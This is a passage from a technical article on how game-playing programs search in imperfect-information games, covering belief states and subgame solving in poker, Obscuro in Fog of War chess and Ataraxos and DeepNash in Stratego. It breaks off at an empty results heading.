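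The program measures these earnings in *counterfactual values*. The counterfactual value of an information set is what a player would earn if they had done everything possible to reach it, while chance and the opponent played as usual. The quitting values in the gadget are counterfactual values, so they measure what an opponent would get by arriving with a certain hand, even if the opponent's current strategy never does so.

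If both players in the first coin game begin by choosing heads half the time, the matcher earns 3/4 on average. Always choosing tails would have earned 1 and always choosing heads 1/2, so the matcher's regrets are 1/4 for tails and −1/4 for heads, and the matcher always chooses tails in the second round. The hider would have paid less with heads, so the hider always chooses heads in the second round. The matcher then earns nothing, but heads would have earned 1. This changes the matcher's regrets to 3/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so in the third round the matcher chooses heads three times in four.

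The strategies keep swinging this way, but their averages over all rounds approach 2/3. In any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the average strategies approach an equilibrium, and the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

### A position together with the beliefs about it

Even a subgame may be too large to solve to the end. Chess programs stop searching after some number of moves and estimate the value of the position, but in a game with hidden state, one number per position is not enough.

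The first coin game shows why. Suppose the hider's program looks one move ahead and uses the values from equilibrium play. Both heads and tails cost 2/3, so nothing in these numbers tells the hider to choose heads two times in three. The real cost depends on how often the hider makes each choice. If the matcher knows the probability p of heads and replies as well as possible, the hider pays the larger of p and 2(1 − p):

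| Probability of heads | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the hider | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

With the value as a function of the belief, the hider can find the lowest cost, which is at 2/3.

A *public belief state* is everything both players have seen, plus the probabilities of what each player may privately know. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a poker game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Now suppose the players cannot see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card. A referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card.

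Both players hear the announcements and see the actions, so both can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card that each player might hold. Nothing known to one player is now hidden from the other, but the strategies and results are the same as before. A position consists of the public actions and these 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each of three actions with each of 52 cards.

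*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a smaller example from Kuhn's three-card poker game, in which Player 1 has checked. The public belief state is the word "check" and two distributions over the three cards. The word alone has no definite value. In one equilibrium, Player 1 checks with every card, so the Jack, Queen and King remain equally likely. In another, Player 1 always bets with a King and bets with a Jack one time in three, so after a check Player 1 has a Jack with probability 40 percent and a Queen with probability 60 percent.

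In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single equilibrium value, so a neural network can learn to estimate it. Acting on a fixed belief is still unsafe, because real opponents do not announce their strategies and, at p = 2/3, every reply is still equally good for the matcher. A program therefore needs a further safeguard, such as the quitting option.

### DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL

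These methods led to superhuman play in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players may bet any amount up to what they have. Earlier programs solved a simplified version before play, with about 10¹⁴ decision points instead of more than 10¹⁶⁰, and translated each real situation into the nearest simplified one. In 2015 one such program, Claudico, lost clearly to a team of professionals. In tests of four others, an opponent could win over three big blinds per hand from each, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. That is four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

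*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) solves the remaining game again each time it has to act and then discards the solution, so it needs no complete strategy in advance. It carries two lists from one decision to the next: the probability of each hand it might hold, given how it has played, and a limit on what the opponent can earn with each hand. The second list supplies the quitting values. DeepStack never estimates the probabilities of the opponent's hands from the opponent's bets, and it leaves both lists unchanged when the opponent acts.

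DeepStack looks at most four actions ahead early in a hand and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond that. One network was trained on 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card, and another on a million after the third. Limiting the depth leaves up to 10¹⁷ decision points. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces them to about 10⁷, which DeepStack can solve in under five seconds on one graphics card. The safety proof does not cover the restriction on bet sizes. In a study of 44,000 hands, DeepStack beat professional players by a statistically significant margin.

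Libratus beat top players in the same year. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), it used a detailed precomputed strategy for the first half of each hand. In the second half, it repeatedly solved the rest of the game to the end during play, which would have taken too much computation earlier in the hand. Brown and Sandholm's safe subgame solving was a key component of Libratus.

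ReBeL, Brown and colleagues' 2020 program, learned the values of public belief states by playing against itself. DeepStack had trained on random situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random, since most would never arise in a real game. ReBeL beat a top professional using much less expert knowledge of poker than earlier programs. In a game without hidden state, its method reduces to something close to AlphaZero. *Student of Games* (2021) likewise uses one algorithm for games with and without hidden state, and builds on DeepStack's repeated solving.

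### From 1,326 hands to 10³³ set-ups

No-limit hold'em is about as large as Go, which has around 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, but hold'em has little private information. A player's two cards can be any of 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 pairs. A public belief state contains one probability for each pair and each player, or 2,652 in all before the shared cards exclude some. The gadget uses a quitting value for each of the opponent's hands, and the network estimates a value for every hand of both players. DeepStack's network simplifies its input by grouping the hands into 1,000 clusters, but a computer can easily store and update the complete lists.

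In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on 40 squares before the first move. Many of the pieces are identical, among them eight scouts, six bombs and five miners. The number of different arrangements is

40! / (8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³.

A complete list of probabilities for one player's set-up in Stratego would have 10³⁰ times as many entries as the list for a poker hand. Reading it once at a billion entries a second would take over a million times the age of the universe, and regret minimization would have to update such lists many times. The number of set-ups is therefore enough to rule out the poker programs' method, even without counting all the possible game states, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts at 10⁵³⁵. Captures and moves exclude many arrangements during play, but the program would have to choose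 its early moves long before the list became manageable.

The theoretical guarantee also weakens as private information grows. When a program solves a subgame again with approximate values, Burch and colleagues prove that exploitability rises by at most

(n − 1)·ε₁ + ε₂,

where n is the number of both players' information sets at the start of the subgame, ε₁ is the exploitability of the original strategy and ε₂ the error in solving the gadget game. With thousands of information sets, a small ε₁ can still give a useful bound. With 10³³, it would have to be almost zero. This is an upper limit, and the actual increase may be much smaller.

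Hidden moves cause a related problem in Fog of War chess, where ordinary subgame solving would have to cover the huge common-knowledge sets described earlier.

### Results for the worst case

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so its results for games depend on how one measures a game's size. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, distinguish games described by their full tree from games described by compact rules. The rules of a board game may fit on a page, but with 30 choices per move its tree has about 10⁵⁹ branches after 40 moves.

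Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that solves two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the full game tree. Hidden information therefore does not make such a game intractable if a computer can store the whole tree. If players can forget what they knew or did, even deciding whether one of them can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

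Reif (1984) showed in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* that, for games given by compact rules, finding the outcome from a starting position can take doubly exponential time. If a description of size n took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, one of size 5 would take about four billion steps, and one of size 10 would take more than 10³⁰⁰. Reif proved this for games built to be as hard as possible. In an easier class, which he called blindfold games, one player cannot change the part of the position that both share. Finding the outcome of these games can still require exponential memory.

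Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023), in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, examined the step before solving, in which a program works out which histories fit what both players have seen. Finding even one such history can be intractable, when the work is measured against the length of the sequence of observations. In their example, a player secretly sets a number of switches to on or off. Each later turn reveals a true statement about three of them, such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Finding a history that fits means finding settings that make every statement true, which is a standard hard problem in computer science.

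Listing all the histories can be done in polynomial time exactly when their number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of play. Hold'em meets this condition because the number of possible deals is fixed and all bets are public. Skat and hearts also meet it, but they have so many possible deals that listing them all is still impractical, even though the number is fixed.

These are worst-case results, and a particular game may have structure that makes the problem easier. In trick-taking card games, Solinas and colleagues can quickly construct one deal that fits the play so far. They then make small random exchanges of cards that keep the deal legal and favour deals consistent with the players' strategies. In a test with the card game Oh Hell, 8,000 such steps gave a good estimate of the value of a position with 544,320 possible histories. With a full 52-card deck, the number of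 histories can exceed 10⁶¹.

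## Fog of War chess: searching with limited orders of knowledge

Ordinary subgame solving starts from the whole common-knowledge set, which in Fog of War chess can exceed 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, never computes this set. Its search accounts for what the opponent might believe but leaves out most higher orders of knowledge. Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game, so each search starts from what remains of the previous one.

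### How Obscuro chooses a move

Before each move, Obscuro lists every position that fits what it has seen. The list usually has no more than a million entries, which a computer can store but not search in a few seconds. The program then takes five steps:

1. It finds the listed positions that already appear in the tree from its previous search. If there are fewer than 256, it adds others from the list at random.
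2. It builds a small game from these positions and from others that the opponent may be considering.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium of this game with a fast form of regret minimization.
4. While it solves the game, it adds new positions to the tree and scores them with Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine.
5. When time runs out, it picks a move from its latest strategy, with limits on how random the choice can be.

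At five seconds per move, the finished tree had about 1.07 million nodes on average, of which about 181,000 came from the previous search. It reached 10.7 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately.

To choose which position to expand next, the program follows a line of play from the start of the small game. One player keeps to the current strategy, while the other also tries moves that look promising or that the search has rarely visited. The players then swap roles. The search may never expand positions that neither player's strategy leads towards, but these can't affect the equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm prove that, given unlimited time, this method still finds an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game if the search covers the game from the beginning.

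The small game begins with one of the two gadgets described earlier. Obscuro uses the max-margin gadget when its current strategy gives the opponent no more than the values from the previous search, whatever the opponent privately knows. Otherwise it uses the resolving gadget, because max-margin would optimize only for the worst case and make the program too pessimistic. The program can switch between the gadgets several times during one search.

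The gadget also determines how randomly Obscuro plays. With the resolving gadget, it always plays the most probable move. With the max-margin gadget, it chooses among at most three moves, and any move other than the most probable one must have kept a positive probability throughout the second half of the thinking time.

### Which positions the program drops

Obscuro keeps every sampled position that is consistent with its own observations. It also keeps positions that its observations rule out but that the opponent, as far as Obscuro can infer, may still consider possible. It drops any position that it can infer the opponent has ruled out, and treats the remaining positions as if they were the whole common-knowledge set.

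In the bishop bluff described earlier, White knows that its queen is not on d1, but Black cannot see the queen. Under this rule, Obscuro keeps the false position with the queen on d1, because Black may believe it. Black then has to choose one reply for both positions, which is why the search can find the bluff.

Now suppose that White can see a black knight only because of the queen's actual position. If the queen were on d1, White would have to consider other squares for the knight. Obscuro drops the positions with the knight on those squares, since Black knows where the knight is. In the remaining game, White therefore plays as if the knight were visible even when the queen is on d1. Obscuro allows this error to keep the game small enough to search.

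Zhang and Sandholm summarize the rule as dropping a position when "we know that the opponent knows that we know" it is false. Their formal definition and pseudocode drop slightly more positions. In the knight example, Black knows that the knight is not on those other squares, but does not know that White knows it, because Black thinks the queen may be on d1. The definition therefore drops the positions with the knight on those squares, even though the summary would keep them.

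### Frozen strategies and short bluffs

The program that Zhang and Sandholm described in 2021 used an earlier version of this method, *knowledge-limited subgame solving*. It also considered false positions that the opponent might believe in, but it kept its own strategy in them fixed. If the queen was really elsewhere, the program kept the probabilities from its previous search for its moves with the queen on d1. Only the opponent's choices could still change the result in those false positions, so the program could reduce the positions to a few numbers and delete them from the tree. This made the game smaller for its linear programming solver.

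Deleting the positions made long bluffs impossible. Suppose the previous search looked four moves beyond the bishop capture. On later turns, the program can search deeper from the true position, but not from the position with the queen on d1. Once play passes the fourth move, the false position disappears, and the program assumes that Black knows the queen is elsewhere, so it has no reason to keep up the bluff.

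Obscuro uses *knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving*. It keeps the false position in the tree, expands it like any other and recalculates how White would play there. This lets it plan a bluff that Black has to respect for many moves. It can also change how often it would make the same moves with the queen on d1, which matters because a bluff works only if White would often make the same moves from a stronger position. Unfreezing adds little overhead because Obscuro's solver works on the tree itself and would have to store these positions anyway.

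### Results against programs and people

| Opponent | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 2021 program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85.1% |
| human players of varied strength | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| the top-ranked human player | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor when it played people. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move, the most popular time limit for the game on Chess.com. Its human opponents in the 100-game series had ratings from 1450 to 2006. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games because of disconnections, opponents who left early or lost on purpose, and similar problems.

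The top-ranked player, rated 2318, played ten games on each of two days, with a night in between to study the first ten. If the two sides were equally strong, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 1.2 percent of the time. Twenty games are enough to show that Obscuro was stronger, but not how much stronger, since a 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 56 to 94 percent. The 2021 program had lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the highest-rated player. It often gained a large advantage against him and then lost it by playing too pessimistically in the endgame.

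In one game against the top-ranked player, Obscuro took advantage of what its opponent could not see. Obscuro was White and had lost a knight or bishop for nothing. It moved its queen from g8 to g1, a1, a7 and then a8, where the queen attacked the black king. This left the white king undefended, and Black could have stopped the attack or launched one of their own if they had known about it. Instead, Black captured on b6 with a knight and lost their king.

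Luck has a large effect on individual games. Most of the 20 games were decided when one side lost material because it did not know where the opponent's pieces were. Zhang and Sandholm attribute many of these losses to reasonable risks rather than poor play.

### What each part contributes

Zhang and Sandholm also tested Obscuro against versions of itself with one feature changed, at five seconds per move.

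| Change to the other version | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| a simple evaluation instead of Stockfish | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| no limits on randomness | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| frozen strategies, as in 2021 | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| both players explore when the tree grows | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| equal weights in the resolving gadget | 10,000 | 53.3% |

Unfreezing clearly helped, but the match does not show how much of the gain came from longer bluffs, because unfreezing also let the program correct poor choices from the previous search.

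The large benefit of limiting randomness is compatible with the earlier argument for mixed strategies, because Obscuro does not compute an exact equilibrium. In an exact equilibrium, every move a player sometimes makes is as good as the others against an equilibrium opponent. Obscuro has only a few seconds to solve an incomplete game, and its probabilities fluctuate as the solver works. A move with a small probability may be a useful surprise or a mistake that the solver has not yet corrected, so removing such moves prevents many mistakes.

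However, the opponent in this test did not study Obscuro's habits, so the match does not measure what the program loses by being more predictable. Obscuro is still somewhat unpredictable even when it always plays the most probable move, because the positions it samples and when it stops solving vary.

More thinking time also helped, but the gains shrank as the time increased. Against a version of itself with half the time per move, Obscuro scored 56.4 percent when it had an eighth of a second and 52.3 percent when it had 16 seconds.

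### Why the method is not safe

Neither version of the method is safe in the subgame-solving sense, because the new strategy can be more exploitable than the old one. Zhang and Sandholm proved this for the frozen method in 2021 with a simple game. Chance picks a number, say from 1 to 100, and shows it only to Player 1. Both players then choose heads or tails, and Player 2 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The number does not affect the payoffs.

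Suppose Player 1's blueprint plays heads 52 percent of the time, whatever the number. This is close to the equilibrium frequency of 50 percent, and its exploitability is only 0.04. If the number is 37, the frozen method keeps the frequency at 52 percent for the other 99 numbers and changes it only for 37. Always playing tails with 37 lowers the overall frequency of heads to 51.48 percent, which is closer to 50, so the method plays tails. It does the same for every other number, so Player 1 always plays tails and the exploitability rises to 1.

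Unfreezing prevents this mistake. Player 2 considers all 100 numbers possible, so the program keeps them all and solves for them together. The positions it keeps are then the whole common-knowledge set, and the usual guarantee applies as long as the program finds the same solution whatever the number is.

In the five-number game described earlier, the unfrozen method can fail where the frozen method can succeed. Suppose Player 1's blueprint is an equilibrium that chooses heads 90 percent of the time with a 1 and 50 percent of the time with a 2 or a 3. If the number is 1, both methods keep only 1 and 2, because Player 2 cannot tell these apart.

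| Method, when the number is 1 | Heads with a 1 | Heads assumed with a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| frozen | 90% | 50% |
| unfrozen, with the max-margin gadget | 40% | 100% |

The unfrozen method assumes that Player 1 would always choose heads when the number is 2. But when the number is actually 2, Player 1 cannot tell it from 3, and the same method leaves the frequency of heads at 50 percent. Player 2 can exploit this mismatch by choosing heads whenever the number is 1 or 2, and then loses an average of 0.7 on those numbers, compared with 0.95 against the blueprint.

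### Replies and safer alternatives

Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that Obscuro has no worst-case guarantee, but they doubt that the usual definition of safety is useful here. Under that definition, the new strategy must do no worse than a blueprint. Obscuro's blueprint comes from an earlier search that looked only a few moves ahead, so such a guarantee would mean little. They also expect the method to help most when the blueprint is poor. In their view, no other form of subgame solving is both practical for this game and based on sound game-theoretic ideas.

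The 2021 tests on small games give some support to this view. The counterexample depends on a blueprint that makes the same mistake everywhere, which the program then overcorrects. Zhang and Sandholm deliberately gave their blueprints systematic errors, and the frozen method still lowered exploitability in every game except a 100-number version of the five-number game, in which each player has only partial information about the number. When they started from exact equilibria, the method did no damage in any game. The tests did not cover the unfrozen method.

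The 2021 paper also proves limited guarantees for the frozen method. If a program stores each solution and uses it only in later games, its exploitability never rises. If its blueprint is an exact equilibrium, applying the method everywhere gives an *affine equilibrium*, a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies in which some weights may be negative. An opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy cannot gain from this, so an opponent must risk being exploited to exploit the program. Both results require a strategy for the whole game, which Obscuro does not have.

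*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a modified version of the frozen method is safe. In medium-sized poker games, the modified version was orders of magnitude faster than solving with the whole common-knowledge set. The paper also introduces a faster variant that limits how the opponent can reach the subgame and act in it. This variant keeps some safety, and it improved play in a two-player version of Mahjong.

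Zhang and Sandholm give two reasons for not using the safe method in Obscuro. First, the method requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every strategy the opponent could play. This is much stricter than the usual requirement, which concerns only the opponent's result at each information set. The new strategy therefore has to stay close to the blueprint, which is a serious drawback when the blueprint is poor. Second, the method removes every position that the program itself has ruled out, so it cannot find long bluffs. They base these objections on how the method works, and the 2026 paper does not report a match between the two approaches.

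*Efficient Subgame Refinement for Extensive-form Games* proposes choosing a varied subset of positions to make knowledge-limited solving safer. It reports a significant improvement over a blueprint in GuanDan, a large card game.

Kubicek and colleagues later tested an unfrozen, knowledge-limited method in large games such as Battleship. Extra computing time helped programs that covered the whole common-knowledge set but seemed to hurt the knowledge-limited one. That program relied on a fixed belief about past play and kept only histories that were possible given its own information, so the result may not apply to Obscuro, which improved with every doubling of its time.

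### An opponent who knows too much

When Obscuro adds a position from its list, it assumes that the opponent knows this is the true position. The search can still find new bluffs from there, because Obscuro's next hidden move can make the opponent's knowledge out of date. But it cannot continue an old bluff, because it assumes that the opponent has already seen through the bluff.

This assumption is pessimistic, and the engine's score for a new position can be too optimistic. The engine may find a winning attack that Obscuro could not play because Obscuro cannot determine which listed position is the true one. Obscuro therefore bases the opponent's quitting value on the engine's score or its own expected result in the previous search, whichever is worse for Obscuro.

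In 2021, Zhang and Sandholm considered partly remedying this by sampling and searching more of the false positions that the opponent might believe in. They expected little benefit and thought it might even weaken the program, which would have had to make up a strategy for positions it had never searched. Obscuro reduces the problem by keeping such positions when they are already in its previous tree, but it still makes the assumption for every position it adds.

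Another weakness is that Obscuro is equally likely to select any unsearched position on its list, even one that only a very poor player would have reached. Li and colleagues point out that uniform sampling often produces positions far from the true one, which makes evaluations less accurate. Zhang and Sandholm suggest using a model of the opponent's behaviour to choose more likely positions.

### Leaf values from an ordinary chess engine

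Stockfish scores the positions at the end of the search as if both players could see the whole board, so a position's score doesn't include the value of keeping a threat hidden or knowing where the enemy king is. It also scores a king and rook against a lone king as an easy win, although in Fog of War chess the side with the rook cannot always force a win.

Better scores for single positions would not fully solve the problem. Even exact equilibrium values can mislead a search, because the value of a position can depend on how often a player would reach it, as the coin game in the previous section showed. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* proposes letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its depth limit. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions they cannot tell apart. With enough strategies to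 choose from, any solution of the shortened game is part of an equilibrium of the full game.

Zhang and Sandholm had no set of good strategies to offer the opponent. They argued in 2021 that single values should still work fairly well, because material is the main factor in any sensible evaluation and both players know what has been captured. A deeper search also reduces the problem by giving the opponent more ways to respond before the engine scores the position.

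A version of the program that evaluated positions by counting only material and visible squares lost heavily to the full program, which shows how much the engine matters. This simpler version still scored 55 percent against the 2021 program, which used an earlier Stockfish, so its better search more than made up for a much cruder evaluation. These matches do not show how much an evaluation designed for hidden information would add.

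Zhang and Sandholm recommend learning such an evaluation for games that have no existing engine. They also note that listing every possible position, as Obscuro does, would be impractical in games with much larger information sets. Both problems apply to Stratego, where the opponent has about 10³³ possible set-ups at the start.

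## Stratego: searching with a learned model of the hidden pieces

A program cannot list all 10³³ set-ups, but it can learn which ones are likely and sample from them. Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program, works this way. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* how they trained it and how it searches before each move without working out what the opponent knows.

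### What an attack reveals

Stratego's board has ten rows of ten squares, with two lakes in the middle that no piece can enter. Before the first move, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them. The players then take turns moving one piece one square forwards, backwards or sideways. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

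| Piece (rank) | Number | Special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Marshal (10) | 1 | loses if the Spy attacks it |
| General (9) | 1 | |
| Colonel (8) | 2 | |
| Major (7) | 3 | |
| Captain (6), Lieutenant (5), Sergeant (4) | 4 of each | |
| Miner (3) | 5 | can capture Bombs |
| Scout (2) | 8 | moves any distance in a straight line |
| Spy | 1 | loses to other pieces, except when it attacks the Marshal |
| Bomb | 6 | cannot move, and beats every attacker except a Miner |
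| Flag | 1 | cannot move |

A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. Both players then see what the two pieces are. The higher-ranked piece stays on the board, and pieces of equal rank are both removed.

Every attack therefore gains information about the opponent's pieces and gives away information about the attacker's. Suppose a Captain attacks a piece that has not moved and is equally likely to be any of the opponent's 40. The Captain wins with probability 23/40, or 57.5 percent. If the target has moved, it cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and the probability rises to 22/33, or 67 percent.

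If the Captain survives, the opponent knows that any Major, Colonel, General or Marshal can take it safely.

Moves that don't attack reveal less than attacks, but they still carry information. Only a Scout can move more than one square, so a longer move identifies it. A piece that chases a known Colonel looks like a General or the Marshal, so a player can bluff by chasing with something weaker.

### DeepNash

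*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's program DeepNash, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network took in what the player could see and gave a probability for each move. DeepNash did not search or make explicit guesses about the opponent's pieces.

Perolat and colleagues describe a game in which DeepNash gave up a Major, a Colonel and other pieces early. In return, it located the opponent's Marshal, General, two Majors and a Colonel. The opponent still had every piece ranked Major or above, but DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent, and it won.

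In another game, DeepNash chased a known Colonel with a Scout. DeepNash had already lost its General, so the human opponent concluded that the pursuer was probably the Marshal and tried to lure it into an ambush by the Spy. The opponent lost the Spy, while DeepNash had risked only a Scout. DeepMind chose these examples from many games, so they show that the program could play such moves but not how often they worked.

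DeepNash won 84 percent of its games against people on the website Gravon and reached the site's all-time top three. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that its 2022 ranking lists only 25 players. The opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

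### Learning without going round in circles

Ataraxos trains two networks together by playing games against itself. The set-up network places the 40 pieces one at a time. The move network chooses moves and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Training makes choices more likely when they lead to better results than expected.

The move network receives only what one player could know. This includes the last 32 moves and a record of how each piece has behaved, such as whether it has threatened, fled from or declined to attack a known Captain. The network can therefore learn what this behaviour suggests about a hidden piece, and what its own pieces' behaviour reveals.

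Simple self-play tends to cycle through strategies without settling. In the coin game described earlier, where matching heads wins 1 and matching tails wins 2, each player kept changing strategy as the other adapted, and only their average strategies settled. Averaging strategies is awkward with neural networks, so Sokota and colleagues instead use two penalties to reduce the swings. One discourages large changes in a single update. The other discourages strategies that are far from a fixed strategy called the *magnet*, which chooses a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random.

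The magnet steadies learning but also distorts play. The table shows the players' strategies in the coin game when each is penalized for departing from a fair coin.

| Weight of the penalty | Hider chooses heads | Matcher chooses heads | Exploitability of the matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 48% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 64% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 67% | 66% | 0.002 |
| none | 67% | 67% | 0 |

Ataraxos therefore starts training with a strong pull towards the magnet and large updates, then reduces both. The weight of the move network's magnet penalty fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 over some 42,000 rounds of training, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The program stayed weak when Sokota and colleagues lowered the weight too slowly. When they lowered it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

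### One more update before each move

After this training, a third network, the *belief network*, learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It is trained on games that the finished program played against itself, where the true pieces are known. It fills in the hidden pieces one at a time, each based on those already filled in, so it can produce likely arrangements without storing a probability for every arrangement.

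During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move in four steps:

1. The belief network draws a sample of possible arrangements. If there are 25 legal moves, it draws about 40.
2. The program tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement. After each, the move network plays the next 39 moves for both sides. These short trial games, called *rollouts*, number about 1,000.
3. The move network estimates the result from the position at the end of each rollout, and the program averages these estimates for each move.
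4. The program adjusts the move network's probabilities once, using these averages, and draws its move at random from the adjusted probabilities.

Step 4 imitates one more update of the kind used in training, but applies only to the current decision. The new probability of a move is proportional to

(e^q · m^0.002 · p^0.02)^(1/0.022),

where q is the average from the rollouts, m is the magnet's probability for the move and p is the move network's. The numbers 0.002 and 0.02 are the weights of the penalties for departing from the magnet and from the move network.

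Suppose there are two legal moves, a quiet one and an attack, each with a different piece, so the magnet gives each a probability of 1/2. The move network plays the quiet move 80 percent of the time and attacks 20 percent of the time. The rollouts give the quiet move an average of 0.10 and the attack 0.13. The new odds of attacking are

(0.2/0.8)^(0.02/0.022) × e^(0.03/0.022) = 0.284 × 3.910 = 1.109.

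The probability of attacking therefore rises from 20 to 53 percent. Other differences between the averages give these results:

| Advantage of attacking | New probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| −0.03 | 7% |
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 31% |
| 0.03 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 73% |
| 0.10 | 96% |

When the two averages are equal, the magnet still raises the probability slightly, from 20 to 22 percent. A program that always played the move with the higher average would attack in all of the last four rows. This formula would in effect do the same without the penalty for departing from the move network. An advantage of 0.03 for attacking would then reduce the quiet move's probability to about three in ten million.

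Caution matters because the value of attacking depends on how often the program attacks. The simulated opponent learned to play against a program that attacks 20 percent of the time in this position. If the program always attacked, a good opponent would respond differently, and the averages would no longer apply. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Sokota makes the same point about bluffs, which lose value as an opponent comes to expect them.

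Sokota and colleagues tested the parts of the search separately. The table gives the Elo rating of each version, a measure of playing strength.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| full search | 2218 |
| no magnet in the final update | 2174 |
| beliefs that suit an opponent who plays at random | 2148 |
| no search | 2095 |
| no penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

The full search's 123-point lead over no search normally corresponds to a score of about 67 percent. In Stratego this figure is only a rough guide, because strong players randomize so much that the gaps between them can shrink. An unrestrained search (last row) did much worse than no search because it exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents did not share.

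### Why this is not determinization

Like determinization, Ataraxos starts its rollouts from complete sampled positions. Its move network then chooses each side's moves using only what that side has seen, whereas in determinization both sides play as if they could see everything.

When a Scout attacks an unknown piece that turns out to be the Marshal, the attacking side knows where the Marshal is in the rollouts that follow and can keep its valuable pieces away. In rollouts that begin with a quiet move from the same sampled position, that side doesn't know and may walk into the Marshal. The difference in results includes the value of the information. Comparing rollouts also accounts for the value of concealment, because the simulated opponent can send the Spy after Ataraxos's Marshal if it has attacked, but has to guess where it is if it stays hidden.

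HyperPlay-II, described earlier, gets a similar effect by giving each simulated player its own samples, but this takes a lot of computation. Ataraxos avoids that computation because its move network has already learned how to act on partial knowledge.

The rollouts therefore show a benefit from obtaining a piece of information only if the network has learned to use it. The search changes only the current move and leaves later moves to the network, so it can make a bluff the network has learned more or less frequent, but it cannot work out a new one that takes several moves.

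### What the theory guarantees

The method comes from *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023). A search is *update-equivalent* to a learning method if, in any situation, it plays each move with the probability that the learning method would give it after one more update. If one more update improves the strategy as a whole, so does using the search at every decision. The search computes this update only for the decision the player faces, whereas poker programs that use public belief states divide their computation among all the hands the players might hold.

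Sokota and colleagues (2023) prove that the search approaches the intended update as the number of rollouts grows. For games where all players share the same payoff, they also prove that a sufficiently small update never makes the strategy worse. They have no such proof for two-player zero-sum games, where they rely on the observation that learning with a magnet reliably converges. Kubicek and colleagues cite a later proof that learning methods of this kind converge to an equilibrium, but that result does not guarantee that every update helps.

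Small tests supported the method. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, searching with only ten sampled positions per move lowered the estimated exploitability of a random player from 78 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a 3 × 3 version of Dark Hex, the estimate fell from 74 to 50.

### Beliefs learned from the wrong opponent

The belief network has learned what a piece is likely to be when the opponent plays like Ataraxos. A person may arrange the pieces differently or chase for other reasons, so the same behaviour may indicate a different piece. The simulated opponent also replies as Ataraxos would.

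In the coin game, a small error in the belief network can greatly change how the matcher plays. Suppose the matcher's network chooses heads two times in three, as in equilibrium. If the belief network correctly puts the hider's probability of heads at 2/3, heads and tails look equally good, and the update lowers the matcher's frequency of heads only to 65 percent. If the belief network puts that probability at 0.65 instead, tails looks better by 0.05, and the same update lowers the frequency to 16 percent. A hider who always chose heads would then lose only 0.16 on average instead of 0.67.

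The coin game exaggerates the danger, because one choice decides the result and the penalties were set for a long game in which a single move usually matters less. To prepare the belief network for unfamiliar opponents, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard way to stop a network from relying too heavily on particular patterns. Their tests suggest that the search can tolerate poor beliefs, since even with beliefs suited to a random opponent, searching was 53 Elo points stronger than playing without search.

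### Results against people

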